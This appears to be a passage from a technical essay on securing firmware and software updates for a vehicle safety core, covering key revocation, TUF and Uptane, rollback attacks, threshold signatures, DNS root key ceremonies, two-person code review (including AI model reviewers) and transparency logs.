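Suppose the table has four keys and the revocation bits are 0000. The manufacturer signs firmware with the first key until someone steals that key. It then releases firmware signed with the second key, and once that firmware has started successfully, it sets the first bit. The bits are now 1000, and the boot code in read-only memory rejects anything signed with the stolen key. The chip can survive three stolen keys this way, but setting the fourth bit would leave it unable to start any firmware.

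Spare keys have an advantage over letting the old key approve the new one, because the factory installed all four before anyone could steal the first, so a thief with one key can't add another. But the manufacturer has to store the spare secret keys separately, or a thief may steal them all at once. It also has to control who can set the revocation bits. If any validly signed firmware can set them, the thief can revoke the three good keys and keep the stolen one.

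Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia for data-centre chips, uses fuses in this way. It also has separate keys for the vendor and the owner, and can require both to sign the firmware.

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, lets the owner's keys change when a device is sold. The current owner signs a command that unlocks the device, and can name the next owner's key in it. The new owner then loads a configuration with new keys and signs a second command to activate it. The chip's maker keeps control of the first stage of firmware throughout. A safety core could divide control in the same way. Its fixed part would set the procedure for passing update authority from one organisation to another, and the current holder would choose only who receives it.

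### Changing the signature method as well as the key

Spare keys don't help if the signature method itself fails. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret key from the public key for RSA and ECDSA, the methods most root keys use. NIST published replacements in August 2024, including ML-DSA. Firmware makers can also use older hash-based methods such as LMS, whose security depends only on a hash function. Each LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, and the signer must track which of its internal one-time keys have been used, because reusing one can allow forgeries. LMS still suits firmware because manufacturers sign it fairly rarely.

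If a device's boot code is in read-only memory and can verify only ECDSA signatures, no later update can add support for a quantum-resistant method such as ML-DSA. Version 2 of Caliptra therefore checks a quantum-resistant signature alongside an ECDSA one. Because both must be valid, an attacker has to break both methods, which also guards against an undiscovered weakness in the newer one. If the chip accepted either signature alone, an attacker would need to break only the weaker method.

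Size matters more in DNS, where ICANN tries to keep replies within 1,232 bytes so that they fit in one packet. An ECDSA signature of the kind ICANN plans to use takes 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420, nearly twice the limit for the whole reply.

ICANN's next root key will use ECDSA instead of RSA, so it will not resist quantum computers either. The root must carry signatures of both kinds during the overlap. To make room, ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) shortens the RSA key that signs the root's everyday records from 2,048 bits to 1,536. Critics objected that this cuts the key's strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. ICANN replied that each of these keys is exposed for only about 110 days, too short a time for an attack with current capabilities. That argument seems sound for signatures that soon go out of use, but it wouldn't work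 for a root key in a car that stays on the road for twenty years.

The overlap will last about two years. ICANN's own security advisers saw no technical reason for that length and suggested ending the overlap once enough resolvers reported having the new key. ICANN refused because these signals had been misleading during the first replacement, when reliance on the old key appeared to fall after revocation and then slowly rose again. It will keep a fixed schedule that it can adjust each quarter, and it promised to publish the criteria for adjustments.

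### Offline devices and stolen keys

Devices that are switched off during the overlap fare very differently in the two systems. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that a PC left switched off until December 2026 can still install the new certificates (Microsoft, 2026). This works because Microsoft signed the updates with the old keys, and PC firmware doesn't check whether the certificate behind a signature has expired.

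A DNS resolver has no such grace period. If it was last online before January 2025 and reconnects after the switch, it will receive a key list signed only by a key it doesn't have, so it can't update automatically. A server installed in late September 2026 from an old disk image with only the old key would also fail to update, because it would not have completed the required 30 days before the switch. In both cases, someone has to install the new key another way.

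That other route may depend on certificates too. PCs use a separate set to recognise the Windows Update servers, and Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026) warns that some of these expire in May and June 2027. A PC that doesn't receive the replacements may lose its connection to Windows Update, the service that delivers them.

Because PC firmware ignores expiry dates, a thief with Microsoft's 2011 key exchange key could still change the lists on any PC that trusts the key. An honest operator stops signing with a key once it expires, but only revocation stops a thief, and many devices will trust the 2011 key for years.

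A theft before the replacement is worse, because the thief can use the old key to approve a new key of their own. The 30-day wait in DNS helps if ICANN notices the theft and the resolver still receives genuine lists. An attacker who controls everything a resolver receives can keep presenting the false key until the wait ends.

The more reliable defences use a key that the thief doesn't have, such as a spare from the factory or a key higher in the hierarchy. The Update Framework, a design for distributing software securely, instead spreads the root's authority over several keys and requires a set number of the old ones to approve any change, so stealing one key is not enough.

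## Update frameworks that survive stolen keys and rollback

The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of the updater for Tor, the anonymity network, and its designers assumed that attackers would steal some of its keys. Fedora, a version of Linux, had faced this risk in August 2008, when an intruder broke into the server that signed its software. Fedora replaced its signing key in case the intruder had obtained it, but sent out the new key in a package signed with the old one. Anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (2010), Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues surveyed the popular update systems of the time and found that they protected weakly or not at all against a stolen key. They designed TUF to prevent any harm if a few keys are stolen and to limit the harm if more are.

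### Four roles with separate keys

In TUF, every piece of software comes with small metadata files that describe it. Four roles sign these files, and each role has its own keys and its own threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign a file before a device accepts it.

| Role | Contents of its file | Where the keys stay | What a thief gains from this role's keys alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
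| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Offline, rarely used | Complete control of updates |
| Targets | The size and hash of each piece of software | Offline | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot (called "release" in 2010) | The current version number of every targets file | Offline, though some projects automate the signing | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot file | Online, signing automatically | The power to hide new updates for a while |

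The thief gains so little because a device reads the timestamp file first, then the snapshot file, the targets file and finally the software. It accepts a targets file only if the snapshot file lists it, and a snapshot file only if the timestamp file points to it. To install malicious software without the root keys, a thief therefore needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together. In practice the targets keys are the main obstacle, because the other two may be kept on a single server. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for the root and targets roles, and consider one key enough for each of the others.

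The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a trial with PyPI, the public collection of Python libraries, the team gave each of more than 8,000 libraries a separate role, so that a developer's stolen key would endanger only that developer's libraries. The snapshot file grew to about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes after compression, which was close to what PyPI's existing tool downloaded on each run.

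A team maintaining a safety core could keep the keys that approve a new core in a safe and have a server confirm every day that no newer core exists. Anyone who broke into the server could delay a new core but couldn't issue one.

### Replacing the root keys

Under The Update Framework's specification, a device leaves the factory with a trusted root file. Suppose its current root file is version N.

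1. The device asks for version N+1 and stops the download if the file exceeds a set size. If there is no version N+1, it goes to step 5.
2. It checks that enough of version N's keys signed the new file to meet version N's threshold, and that enough of version N+1's own keys signed it to meet the new threshold. Each key counts only once.
3. It checks that the number in the file is exactly N+1.
4. It saves the file as its trusted root and returns to step 1, looking for the next version.
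5. It checks that the last root file it accepted has not expired.

If a signature or number is wrong, the device discards the file, keeps the root it had and tries again at the next update.

The old keys' signatures show that the existing authority approves the change, and the new keys' signatures show that the new holders can use their keys. Without the second check, someone who copied the wrong public keys into version N+1 could leave the device requiring signatures that nobody can make.

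Suppose a car leaves the factory with root version 1 and then spends several years in storage. Meanwhile the manufacturer changes the root keys twice.

| Root version | Keys | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B, C | 2 |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, F | 3 |
| 3 | C, D, E, F, G | 3 |

The holders of keys B, C and D sign version 2. Three signatures are enough, because B and C meet the old threshold and all three meet the new one. The holders of C, D and E then sign version 3, and their signatures satisfy both version 2's rule and version 3's.

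When the car comes out of storage, it can't verify version 3 directly. It has only the keys A, B and C, which match one of the three signatures, and it needs two matches. It has to fetch version 2 first, which it can verify with B and C and which lists the keys D, E and F. It can then verify version 3. It doesn't matter if version 2 expired years ago, because the car checks the expiry date only on the last file.

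The manufacturer has to keep every root file available for as long as any old car might need it. A car can then catch up after missing any number of key changes, unlike the DNS resolver that stays offline through the overlap.

### What the car can conclude

A root file is genuine if the rightful keyholders agreed to issue it. The argument that the car accepts only genuine root files depends on the assumptions that nobody can forge a signature, that an honest keyholder signs only files the group has agreed on, and that, for each version the car moves on from, thieves hold fewer keys than that version's threshold.

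The proof is by induction. Version 1 is genuine because the factory installed it. Suppose version k is genuine and has threshold t. The car accepts version k+1 only if it is signed with at least t different keys from version k. Thieves have at most t − 1 of those keys, so at least one honest holder signed it. Honest holders sign only what the group agreed on, so version k+1 is genuine too. The same step applies to every later version.

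The car can't verify that version 3 is the newest, since an attacker may be withholding version 4. It also can't verify that the keyholders chose well or that the software they approve is good.

This induction depends on a fixed procedure, as does the Orange Book's argument about secure states. It justifies replacing the keys and thresholds but not replacing the program that checks them, so the regress remains for that program.

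The argument also fails if thieves steal enough keys to meet the threshold of any version the car still has to update from. Suppose a thief steals B and C after the manufacturer has published version 2. The car in storage is still at version 1, where B and C are enough to approve a new version. The thief can write a false version 2 that lists the thief's own keys, sign it with B, C and those new keys, and send it to the car. The car accepts it and from then on rejects the manufacturer's genuine root files. A car that already has the genuine version 2 is safe from this attack, because version 2 requires three keys.

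Thefts also add up over time, so a thief who stole B one year and C five years later could still attack the stored car. The manufacturer could have avoided this by using five new keys in version 2 and destroying A, B and C once they had signed version 2. Old cars would need only the signatures already in the file.

If thieves steal enough keys to reach the threshold, the operator has to deliver a new root by some other route. The specification advises assuming that attackers have already taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

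### Attacks that use genuine files

An attacker who controls the network can replay old, genuine files without any keys. The Update Framework's *Security* lists several such attacks, along with one that requires temporary control of some keys.

In a rollback attack, the attacker offers an older version with a known flaw. The device stores the version number of each metadata file it has accepted and refuses a lower one. It also rejects a new snapshot file that omits a targets file listed in the previous snapshot.

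In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the current files so that the device never learns of a newer version. Expiry dates limit how long this can last. If the servers that distribute copies synchronise once a day, Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp file should be valid for at least a day or two. The root file can be valid for years, partly because signing it often would expose its keys. The device can tell from an expired file that something is wrong, but the attacker can still block the update. TUF leaves the response to the system that uses it. This decision is awkward for the car's safety core, because running an outdated core may be dangerous, but refusing to start makes the car useless.

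Expiry dates also require a reliable clock. Anyone who can set the device's clock back can make an expired file look valid.

A mix-and-match attack combines genuine files that never belonged together. For example, if release 8 of the brake controller needs release 5 of a sensor driver, an attacker might offer release 8 with release 4 of the driver, and every signature would be valid. The snapshot file prevents this by listing the versions that were on the server at the same time.

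A fast-forward attack uses the rollback defence to block the operator's own updates. A thief with the snapshot and timestamp keys announces that the targets file has reached version 4,000,000,000. When the operator regains control and publishes the real version 58, devices reject it as a rollback. To repair this, the operator issues a root file with new snapshot and timestamp keys. When either set of keys changes, a device deletes its stored snapshot and timestamp files, including the inflated version numbers. The device then briefly has no record of the previous versions, so its protection depends on the thief not having the new keys.

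### Counters that cannot go down

These defences fail if an attacker can rewrite the device's storage, because restoring an old copy of the disk also restores the old version numbers. Hardware designers therefore use monotonic counters, which can go up but never down. Each firmware image carries a security version number, and the boot code rejects any image whose number is below the counter, even if its signature is valid.

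The simplest counter is a row of fuses. The chip burns one more fuse for each step and counts the burnt ones. It can't use ordinary binary counting because going from 01 to 10 means changing a 1 back to 0, and a burnt fuse can't be restored. A manufacturer that used one fuse every three months would run out of 32 after eight years, and a car on the road for twenty years would need 80. Manufacturers can make the fuses last by raising the security version only when a release fixes a serious flaw. A counter in rewritable memory can go much higher, but then the circuit that stops anyone from lowering it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

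Rollback protection conflicts with the basic maintenance rule of going back to the last version that worked. Suppose release 6 of a safety core has security version 3, and release 7 brakes too late on wet roads. If release 7 also has security version 3, the manufacturer can return every car to release 6. But if release 7 fixed a security flaw, it has security version 4, and once a car has burnt the fourth fuse it can't run release 6 again.

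Google's Pixel 6 phones had this problem in August 2022. The update to Android 13 raised the minimum boot loader version, so owners could not go back to Android 12. Like many phones, the Pixel 6 keeps two copies of its system so that it can fall back on the other if one fails. After the update, the second copy could still hold an old boot loader that the phone would refuse to run. Google advised people who installed the update by hand to put the new boot loader in both copies.

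One precaution is to raise the counter only after the new version has started successfully, as Android's boot design does. Until then, an attacker can still install the old version. Starting successfully is also weak evidence that a safety core works. A longer trial gives engineers more time to find faults, but it also leaves the old flaw open to attackers for longer.

The manufacturer can instead roll forward by adding the security fix to the code of release 6 and signing the result as release 8 with security version 4. This preserves the protection, but someone has to build, verify and sign the new release while cars are running the faulty one. TUF makes this easier when there is no hardware counter, because its version numbers belong to the metadata. An operator can list an old file in a new targets file without changing the old file.

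### Uptane and its two repositories

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, or electronic control units (ECUs), that run the brakes, engine, locks and so on. Different cars need different combinations of software, so a server has to select the software for each car. If this server also held the keys used to approve the software, anyone who broke into it could send malicious code to every car.

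Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, uses two repositories with separate keys. People control the Image repository, which holds the software and changes infrequently. Its keys can stay offline. The Director repository is an automated service that reads a report of what a car has installed and signs instructions for that car. Each repository has its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

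A primary ECU downloads the metadata from both repositories and checks that the two sets agree. It then passes updates to the secondary ECUs, which check them again. Full verification covers all the metadata from both repositories. An ECU with little computing power may do partial verification, which must cover at least the Director's targets file. The standard forbids wireless updates for ECUs that can't do even partial verification.

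An attacker who steals only the Director's keys can't make a fully verifying ECU install new malicious code, because the Image repository would not list it. The attacker can still choose genuine software that is outdated or made for different hardware. Uptane therefore recommends, but does not require, that both repositories list a release counter for each image, to prevent rollback, and the hardware models the image fits.

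Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) tested the design's security in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. They used Tamarin, a prover for cryptographic protocols, to determine whether an attacker on each connection could insert new messages, only replay old ones, or do neither, and then added these abilities to a model of the update process. Kind 2, a model checker, searched for a sequence of events that would break a security property, or proved that none existed. The tools reached an answer in 69 of 72 combinations of attacker and property.

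The analysis found six new vulnerabilities as well as five known ones. It concentrated on secondary ECUs that do partial verification, with these results when the recommended protections were in place:

| What the attacker controls | What the analysis found |
| --- | --- |
| Messages outside the car | Can freeze updates. Provably can't roll back software or install malicious software |
| Messages inside and outside the car | Can also leave the car with incompatible software. Provably can't install malicious software. No answer on rollback |
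| The same messages and the Director's signing keys | Can roll back software and install malicious software |

The last row matters most, because the Director's keys are online and easier to steal. The Image repository doesn't protect ECUs that do only partial verification against such a theft, although an earlier analysis had concluded that installing malicious software also required that repository's targets keys. A safety core should therefore run on an ECU that can do full verification.

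In the freeze attack, the attacker blocked the messages that give an ECU the time and replayed old metadata. The standard didn't clearly require the ECU to stop the update when it received no valid time, and the accompanying guidance was inconsistent. An ECU that continued would use its last known time and accept expired files. Samuel and colleagues had warned about unreliable clocks fourteen years earlier.

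The team also found that an attacker without any keys can roll back the software if the manufacturer omits two optional protections together, by not raising the version number when it changes a metadata file and by leaving out the release counters. Either omission might seem harmless, for instance if the manufacturer regards two releases as equivalent. Kind 2 can identify which missing protections contribute to an attack, so the team did not have to repeat the analysis for all 16 combinations of four optional features.

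Uptane's standards group confirmed the findings and began revising its documents. Lorch and colleagues analysed the written standard because they knew of no complete, freely available implementation. A particular manufacturer's cars may therefore have fewer of these flaws or different ones.

Their model also depends on simplifications. An earlier Tamarin analysis by Ioana Boureanu needed more than 20 hours for some proofs and never finished others. Lorch and colleagues combined several steps of the protocol into one, and proved that this neither hides attacks nor creates false ones for the properties they studied. *A Formal Framework for Security Testing of Automotive Over-The-Air Update Systems* uses a formal model of Uptane to generate attacks and then tries them on a working test system. This can reveal mistakes in the code that an analysis of the standard would miss, but passing the tests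 doesn't prove that no other attack exists.

### Verified updates on very small devices

*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) also applies formal methods to UniSUF, an update protocol for vehicles, and *Towards Formal Security Verification of Over-the-Air Update Protocol* applies them to UpKit, which updates connected devices. A proof about a protocol is of little use if malware already controls the device and ignores the protocol. This is a particular risk on the cheapest microcontrollers, which lack the memory protection that larger computers use to keep programs apart. PURE and CASU address this risk with small hardware monitors that software can't switch off.

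PURE, published by Ivan De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues in 2019, lets a distant verifier confirm that a device has installed an update, erased its memory or reset itself. It builds on VRASED, a verified form of remote attestation in which a small program in read-only memory computes a keyed hash of the device's memory. The hardware lets only this program use the key. After sending an update, the verifier requests a fresh hash and compares it with the value that the new software should produce. Malware can block the update, but it can't forge the hash that would show the update was installed.

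The team wrote the hardware's rules in temporal logic, which describes what must hold at each moment as a system runs, and used a model checker to verify the circuit against them. They also showed mathematically that anyone who could fake PURE's evidence could also break VRASED's attestation. PURE added about 0.4% to the hardware, not counting what VRASED itself needs. Producing the combined evidence of update, erasure and reset took hundreds of milliseconds.

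PURE detects a failed update but does not keep malware out. CASU (De Oliveira Nunes et al., 2022) prevents unauthorised changes to the software. Its monitor watches the processor and resets the device if anything except the trusted update program tries to write to program memory, or if the processor tries to run code from data memory, where an attacker might have placed it. The update program accepts new software only with a valid authentication code computed from a secret key.

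CASU also verifies its monitor with temporal logic and a model checker, on a design based on the MSP430, a simple low-power processor. The extra hardware equals roughly 5% of that processor's logic. CASU does not stop an attacker from exploiting a bug to run pieces of the approved software in the wrong order, because such an attack does not change program memory.

Both designs assume that nobody physically tampers with the chip, and both rely on a secret key that the device shares with whoever manages its updates. A thief who copies the manager's key can make a CASU device install anything without violating any property the team proved about the monitor.

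## Who may approve a change: thresholds, two-person rules and public logs

The Update Framework's thresholds are k-of-n rules, under which a change needs approval from at least k of n keyholders. Such a rule guards against key theft and lets the group keep approving changes after some holders lose their keys.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose five people hold one key each, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing any given key during the life of a product. Under a 3-of-5 rule, they can approve a false safety core only if they steal at least three keys. If the thefts are independent, the probability is

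10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The terms cover thefts of exactly three, four and five keys, and the 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five.

Holders can also lose keys. The group can't approve anything once three keys are lost, which again has a probability of 0.12% if each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing their key. Any other threshold lowers one risk and raises the other.

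| Rule | Thieves can approve a change | Holders are locked out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

The choice of threshold depends on whether a false core or a lockout would do more damage. A false core could disable the brakes of every car at once, while a lockout leaves the existing core running, so a car manufacturer might prefer to require 4 of 5 approvals. That reasoning fails if the existing core has a dangerous flaw, because a lockout would prevent anyone from fixing it.

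These figures also depend heavily on the thefts being independent. Suppose all five holders keep their keys on the same model of security token, and there is a 1% chance that someone finds a flaw exposing every token of that model. Even if each key's total risk stays at 5%, the chance that thieves get at least three keys rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. A 5-of-9 rule would cut the risk to 0.003% if the thefts were independent, but only to 1% with the shared flaw. Buying tokens from several makers would help much more than adding keys.

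### Separate signatures, shared secrets and threshold signatures

The simplest way to enforce a k-of-n rule is to store n public keys on the device and count the valid signatures, as The Update Framework does. Anyone can then see who approved a release. But every device needs a new list of keys when the membership changes.

Under a shared-secret scheme there is only one signing key. Adi Shamir's method from 1979 divides it into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. For a 2-of-3 rule, a dealer hides the secret in a straight line. If the secret is 42, the dealer might pick the line y = 42 + 5x and give the holders its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Any two points fix the line, and therefore its height at x = 0, which is the secret. The holders of 47 and 52 calculate 2 × 47 − 52 = 42. One point alone fits a line through any secret. (Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo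 a large prime, and a 3-of-5 rule uses a parabola, because it takes three points to fix one.)

The holders have to rebuild the whole key on one computer to sign. Whoever controls that computer can copy the key and then sign without anyone's approval.

A true threshold signature avoids this because the shares never come together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024), in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify a widely used version. It relies on a convenient property of Schnorr signatures, whose main component is

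z = r + c × s

where s is the secret key, r is a fresh random number, and c is a hash that depends on the message. Since the formula only multiplies s by a number and adds another, the holders can each compute a part. In the toy example, one holder contributes r₁ + c × (2 × 47) and another contributes r₂ − c × 52. The parts add up to (r₁ + r₂) + c × 42, which is a valid signature under the key 42, although neither holder has learned that key. In FROST, the signers commit to their random numbers in one round and compute their parts in the next, which prevents a dishonest signer from combining several signing sessions into a forgery.

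A device checks a FROST signature against one ordinary public key, so it doesn't need k or n. This suits a key in permanent memory, since the group can issue new shares without changing the key when its membership changes. But the signature doesn't show who took part, and if k former members keep their old shares, they can still sign together. For a safety core, separate signatures may be worth the extra space because they show investigators who approved a bad release.

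### The DNS root key ceremony

ICANN keeps the secret half of the DNS root key in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network. The key is whole inside each module, so the quorum depends on locks and procedures as well as cryptography. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people to gain access to a module and activate it:

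- A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room.
- Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the modules and the activation material.
- Three of seven crypto officers bring the physical keys to the deposit boxes that hold the activation material.

The crypto officers come from the internet community. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, PTI (the ICANN affiliate that operates the key) or Verisign (which signs the root's everyday records). ICANN and Verisign staff, external auditors and occasional guests also attend, according to CircleID (2023). APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the community representatives, describes how ICANN staff follow a script step by step while the others check seals and serial numbers. ICANN streams the ceremony live, and IANA publishes the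 scripts, audit logs and photographs in *DNSSEC Information*.

The key that encrypts ICANN's backup of a hardware security module's contents is split among seven share holders. If ICANN has to restore a module, five of them must combine their shares to rebuild the key.

IANA estimates that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding enough colluders is less than one in a million. This relies on other roles as well as the crypto officers, since the chance of at least three dishonest officers among seven is 0.38%. The estimate assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', so it doesn't cover a government or criminal group that pressures several people at once.

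Availability has the same weakness. If each of seven officers had an independent 5% chance of missing a ceremony, fewer than three would be available only about once in 166,000 ceremonies. In 2020 the pandemic stopped nearly all of them from travelling at once. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) identifies this as the obstacle to the key replacement planned for 2021, and dates the return to normal face-to-face ceremonies to 2022. ICANN kept routine signing going in April 2020 by having officers send their deposit-box keys to its staff, who signed nine months of records in one session while the officers watched remotely. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it gave ICANN employees keys that the rules had deliberately assigned to outsiders.

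Some shared causes of failure remain. Both ceremony sites are in the United States, and an APNIC article raises the concern that government action could keep representatives out. A much smaller problem, a failed safe lock, once delayed a ceremony by two days.

### Two-person review of source code

Keyholders usually sign a finished release without reading every line. A two-person rule for source code applies earlier, when someone proposes a change. SLSA, a set of industry requirements for protecting the software supply chain, reserves its highest source level for projects that enforce this rule.

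SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of development that releases come from. They can be the author and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The approval covers only the final version, so if the author edits the code during review, someone must review the edits too. It also applies only where it was given, so an attacker can't get code into the safety core by having it approved for an experiment.

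A trusted person must be a human, but an organisation may give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception, for example to update outside libraries. No single person should be able to change the robot's code or identity, because that person could then bypass the two-person rule.

Administrators can also change the approval rule itself. Under SLSA, if a project switches off two-person review and later restores it, the record of continuous enforcement restarts from the date it was restored, so users of the software can see the gap.

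A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers miss different things. If each independently misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time. If they share a blind spot, both can miss it up to 20% of the time. Two colleagues who learned from the same manual and misread the same sentence of the specification are probably closer to 20%.

In the 1980s, software engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, in which independently written programs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to common design strategies,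 overlapping reasoning and shared readings of ambiguous specifications. Les Hatton later found that several versions can still be more reliable than one, even without independence. Several reviewers are probably more reliable than one too, but multiplying their error rates as if their mistakes were independent exaggerates the gain.

### When models write and review the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company describes these bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed, so the result seems to measure how well Claude reviews people's code more than how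 well it reviews its own.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. AI agents are already involved in more than one in five reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*.

Under SLSA's definitions, a model can't count as the second person in a two-person review. If one engineer asks a model to write a change and then approves it, only one trusted person has agreed to the change, however many models have also reviewed it. The organisation needs either another human reviewer or a standing exception for the model.

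Some early evidence bears on whether a model reviewer adds an independent check. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review and rewrite them without running the code. The table shows how many of the final solutions passed.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
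| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review of its own work fixed three solutions and broke three. GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions but made Claude's worse, so using a different model did not guarantee a useful review. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers' findings overlap, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts. Two reviews by the same model had 52% of their combined findings in common, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had apparently written the originals, caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4,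 so some or all of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The same-model records also lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

Choosing a different developer's model may help less as models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Models grading other models also tended to accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

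Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing code, and all three studies looked only at unintentional mistakes. A two-person rule is also meant to stop an insider who introduces a flaw on purpose, and none of the studies tested that. On this evidence, a model reviewer is a useful extra filter for changes to a safety core, but it would be rash to count it as one of the required approvals.

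### Public logs

An outsider can't tell from the approval rules what the approvers have approved. A manufacturer, or a thief with enough keys, could sign a special version of the core and send it to a single car. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public record whose entries the operator can add but not change or remove, and devices reject any release that isn't in it.

Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which condenses the whole log into one hash. Suppose the log contains eight releases, A to H. The operator hashes each release, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, which gives hashes for AB, CD, EF and GH. Repeating this gives hashes for ABCD and EFGH, and finally a root hash for all eight. The operator signs the root hash together with the size of the log.

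An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log. For C, the operator sends the hashes of D, AB and EFGH. The device hashes C and combines the result with D's hash to get the hash of CD. It combines that with the hash of AB to get the hash of ABCD, and then with the hash of EFGH to get the root. If this matches the signed root, C is in the log. Eight entries need three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more, so a million entries need about 20. With 32-byte hashes, that proof is 640 bytes long.

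A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a device last saw the log when it held A to D, and stored the root hash of ABCD. The operator now sends the hash of EFGH, and the device checks that the two combine to give the new root. If the operator had altered or removed C, the old hash would no longer fit. (Logs of other sizes may need a few more hashes.)

A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, one containing a malicious release for the victim and another for everyone else. Each log passes its own consistency checks, so the victim's device can't detect the deception. Independent servers called witnesses prevent this by comparing what the operator shows different people. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Devices accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

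If k of n witnesses must sign a root before devices accept it, any two accepted roots share at least 2k − n signers. With ten witnesses and a threshold of seven, at least four must have signed both. An honest witness won't sign two contradictory roots, so an operator has to corrupt at least four witnesses to show different logs to different people. As with keyholders, the protection is weaker if the witnesses all run the same flawed software.

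### A log detects a bad release but does not prevent it

The operator of a log doesn't judge the entries, so a malicious core gets a valid inclusion proof too. The log helps only if someone examines the core, recognises the problem and can still revoke it.

Since 2019, the Go programming language's tools have checked the hash of each library new to a project against a public log run by Google, so that every developer gets the same code for a given version. In February 2025 the security firm Socket reported a malicious Go package, available since 2021, whose name resembled that of a popular database library. The log could be used to confirm that everyone who downloaded the package had received the same copy, but not to detect that the code was malicious.

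Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, uses a log to replace long-lived keys. A developer signs in with an existing account, gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the software and discards the key, so there is no old key to steal. Someone who takes over the account can still sign software in the developer's name, but the signature appears in the log, where the developer can find it by monitoring entries under their identity.

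Devices differ in whether they check the log automatically. Google logs the system images of Pixel phones, but owners have to use a computer to check their phone against the log. Apple automated the check for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers that can attest that they are running logged software, which stops Apple from quietly using an unlogged version. Apple promised to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, so a server could run a flawed version for up to three months before outside researchers saw it.

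*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias et al., 2017) aims to move more of the checking ahead of release. A threshold of developers signs the source code. A group of independent servers then checks those signatures, compiles the source, compares the result with the proposed program, and jointly signs the release. Devices accept only releases with this joint signature. For Debian Linux packages, the process took an average of five minutes per release. It blocks programs that don't match their source, but the servers will approve flawed source code if enough developers have signed it.

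CHAINIAC also stores releases in a chain linked both forwards and backwards. When the group of servers changes, the old group signs a link to the new one, and longer links skip over many releases. A car left in storage for years could therefore catch up in a few steps instead of fetching every version. CHAINIAC spreads trust over many servers, but the regress remains because the old group still approves its successor.

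A safety core could also require each release to appear in the log for a waiting period before any car installs it. This would give reviewers time to object, but it would also delay urgent repairs.

### Joint approval of rules for AI chips

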